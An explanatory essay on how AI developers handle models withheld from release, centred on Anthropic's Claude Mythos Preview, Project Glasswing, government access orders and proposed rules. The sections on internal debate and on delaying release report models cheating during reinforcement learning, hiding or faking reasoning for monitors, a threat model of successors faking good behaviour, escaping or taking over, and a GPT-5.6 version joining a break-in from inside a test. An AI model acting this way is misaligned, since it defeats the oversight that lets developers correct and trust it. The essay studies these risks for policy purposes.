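A company must still decide what to do with a finished model that it judges too dangerous to release, or that needs so much computation that it could serve only a few customers. The company has five main options, and Anthropic has used the first four within its Claude Mythos family.

| Option | What it prevents | What remains | Example |
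|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep it inside** | Misuse by outsiders | Sabotage, theft and misuse by staff | Anthropic's Model 2 |
| **Limited release** | Most outside misuse, while chosen users benefit | Leaks through partners; favouritism | Claude Mythos Preview |
| **Narrower products** | Direct use of abilities that the product does not need | Tricks that get around the limits; the full model still runs inside | Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes |
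| **Release later** | Misuse before safeguards are ready | A period when only insiders have the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| **Stop using it** | Harm from the model's own work | Theft of the stored weights | OpenAI's long-running model, during its pause |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided to offer it only to organisations that would use it for defence.

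Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, and the company still rated the catastrophic risks as low. The best-known decision to withhold a model therefore rested on management's judgement, and a rival with the same model and policy could have sold it to anyone.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme for selected users on 7 April, with eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so a group of mostly very large companies knew about it before the public did.

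Partners could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

The restrictions failed on the first day. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web, a small group that hunts for unreleased models on the chat service Discord gained access, apparently by guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a contractor for an outside firm. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

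The White House then objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to security and a shortage of computing capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). After several more weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic announced places for about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

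Anthropic released the next model in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous uses, went on general sale. Fable 5 was available by 12 June, so the public got a model of Mythos Preview's class at most 108 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release. It later described thousands of hours of tests on Fable's safeguards, but an outsider cannot tell what changed between 2 and 12 June.

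On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic shut them off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific reason and that the company understood the concern to be a way around Fable's filters. According to the company, the one demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

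The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic has since moved from inviting users to taking applications. In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November version is open to vetted security teams and life scientists at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% below the original price. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

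### How much the head start helped defenders

Supporters saw little alternative to a restricted launch. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said it "sounds necessary to me" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argued that a general release would have given anyone with a credit card a large supply of new attacks on nearly all the world's software.

An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

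Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic acknowledged that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, yet it had put $100 million into credits for the model and only $4 million into donations to the organisations that support this work. The credits can also pay for writing patches, but someone still has to review each patch.

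Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, which suggests it is better than other models at carrying out long attacks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws.

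Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

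Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it checks are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 247 entries are 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implies. But 2,096 findings are still waiting for a fix, and maintainers may reject more of them.

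The pace of repair matters because the head start is temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Its May figures implied about 3,900 serious flaws in the open-source projects it had scanned. Even if all 421 fixes in the higher five-month count were for serious flaws, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the rest at that rate. Glasswing gave companies that could repair their own products a much larger advantage than it gave everyone who depends on volunteers.

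### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November some employees were arguing for much longer restrictions. Mills, reporting for Axios on 24 November, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies and the wider research community were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

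The sources worried mainly about control. More capable models find more ways to cheat during reinforcement learning. Monitors rely on reading a model's reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid it or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, but others did not, and several feared that executives would put profits first.

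OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

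Neither reply included a condition under which the company would stop using a model internally. Yet if the sources are right that the models are hard to control even in tests, keeping them from customers does not address the main problem. Stopping training, as some employees want, is a more consistent response to that danger.

Mills also described a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the company while outsiders use products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, already works roughly this way. A customer can get a flaw fixed but can't ask the model to attack somebody else. The company still keeps the general-purpose model for its own research, so insiders have more access than outsiders.

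### The case for holding back

When a company is unsure how dangerous its model is, it has reason to start with a small group of users. Giving too few people access is easier to correct than giving too many, because the company can widen access later but cannot undo an attack carried out with the model. Delaying wider access also gives defenders the first chance to find flaws. This is especially valuable in hacking, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a defender who fixes one first removes it for everyone who installs the update.

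The argument for delaying release is weaker if a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards, and it doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. A company should be able to name what it is waiting for, such as a filter that passes a specified test or repairs to particular systems, so that people can tell when the delay is no longer needed.

### The case against delaying release

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The author describes the essay as tentative. Its central argument has three steps:

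1. A company uses a model internally to automate AI research.
2. That model helps build a more capable successor, and so largely determines the successor's goals.
3. The successor becomes capable of taking over, either for its own ends or for a few people who control it.

A check before the successor's public release comes too late. By then the successor might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people deciding what to do with it, or escape from the company, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. The danger began when the earlier model started its research, which it could do without being released.

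Delaying release also has drawbacks. If only insiders have the strongest models, power is more concentrated, society has less time to adapt, and outside researchers cannot study the models or use them for safety work. The essay's author thinks that sharing a model only with selected partners loses most of the benefits of a general release, and would have released Mythos soon after training.

Rules tied to release make the problem worse. For example, a company that delays releasing a model also delays the transparency report that California requires. For this reason, the essay lists California's law and the EU AI Act among measures that might do more harm than good, though its author is far from confident of this. The criticism leaves out the duties in both laws that already apply to internal use, but those duties produce far less public information.

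The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, although the net effect over several years is less clear. The author also concedes that releasing a model lets rivals use it for their own AI research or train on its output, which would speed up the whole field. The author considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of release and suggests blocking such uses.

A stronger proposal, made in a footnote, is that companies release models able to automate most AI research before using them for that research themselves. This would directly address the secret lead, but a model that capable would probably also be very good at hacking, and releasing it would give criminals access before defenders had any head start. Slower internal use would also reduce the danger of a secret lead, without giving criminals that access.

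### What divides the two sides

Much of the dispute is about whether outsiders misusing a model are a larger danger than the company's own use of it. The record so far suggests that internal use is the larger danger. Almost all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Sobhan reported that in late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. That limit did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, in which a version of GPT-5.6 took part from inside an OpenAI test.

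This evidence is skewed, however, because a shortage of such cases may mean that the restrictions kept criminals from reaching the models. The Discord group did gain access to Mythos Preview, and nobody has reported an attack by its members, but a few curious hobbyists are a poor guide to what organised criminals would do.

Who should have access also depends on the danger. AI Futures Notes suggests that biological weapons are harder to defend against than hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders. That favours a general release with strong filters, and access to the restricted capabilities for vetted biologists. Filters against hacking hinder defenders much more often, so a period of limited release is more useful for that danger.

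The two sides also make different assumptions about what outsiders can see. If a regulator knows about all internal models and independent evaluators can examine them, a company can delay release without leaving society uninformed. Companies can disclose information about a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did when it published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos Preview while refusing to sell it. But disclosure does not give outsiders the model's power, so a bank that can read about a model but not use it is no better defended.

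### Rules for a withheld model

A law could limit how long a company may keep a model secret. The company would have 45 days from the start of internal use to tell the public that the model existed, roughly what it could do and why it was not on sale. Mythos Preview, announced after 42 days, would just have met that deadline. The regulator could grant a short extension, for example while a software maker repaired a flaw that the announcement would expose. Requiring the company to release the model or stop using it after a fixed period would be a mistake, since the deadline might force the release of a dangerous model or interrupt work on its safeguards.

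The company has to say why it is holding a model back, because each reason calls for a different response. If the model is too expensive to release, the company needs to set a price or a queue for access. Safety doesn't justify special treatment for a model that the company is keeping as a commercial advantage.

A company that gives defenders and researchers access to a model held back from release should publish its criteria for choosing them and let rejected applicants appeal. Anthropic's criterion from June, the number of people an attack could affect, is a good start. Applicants' ability to fix flaws should count too, and maintainers who can't fix them should get paid help along with the model.

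Adding partners also raises the risk that an outsider gains access. If each partner independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools. At that scale, the company has to assume that some accounts will leak, so it needs logging, usage limits and a way to close an account immediately, which is far easier than recovering stolen weights.

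Glasswing began with organisations that had software to defend. Independent researchers who want to test Anthropic's claims need their own places in the programme, and the right to publish once the makers have fixed any flaws. Anthropic has said it will give priority to safety testers in later expansions.

**Government access.** The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

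Officials need this kind of access to protect government networks and warn others. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it has a reason to keep some of the flaws a model finds rather than report them. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. An agency that tests a model to protect the public should not also be free to use it for attacks, at least not without an outside body checking what happens to the flaws.

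Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to challenge. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, its thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a developer has few ways to dispute a classified decision about its model. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Officials could use such a system to reward friendly companies with early access and punish others, and nobody outside could prove it.

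Another weakness of the June order against Anthropic was that it divided users by nationality. It would have let an American employee keep using the models for any purpose while barring a foreign colleague who worked on their safeguards. Some European politicians called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process should provide written reasons, a deadline for review and a right of appeal, and it should cover internal use as well as sales.

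**Access priced by inference cost.** A security scan that reads 90 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $3,500 at the original Mythos Preview price and $1,120 at the Mythos 5.2 price. A large bank could run thousands of such scans, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library the bank depends on might not be able to afford one. Neither price would deter a hostile state, so a high price does little for security.

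A company that withholds a model because it is expensive to run could instead sell access at cost and let buyers decide whether it is worth the price. A regulator could cap the price for defenders at the cost of inference and have an auditor check that figure against the company's computing records. The company would also reserve some capacity for those who cannot pay. Glasswing's credits were a voluntary version of this. Split evenly among the first 50 or so organisations, the $100 million in credits would have paid for about 570 of these scans each.

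When computing power runs short, someone has to decide which users get it first. The White House's objection in April raised the possibility that new partners would leave less for the government. A published order of priority, with hospitals and power networks ahead of ordinary commercial users, would settle such disputes better than private talks between the company and officials who also want to use the model.
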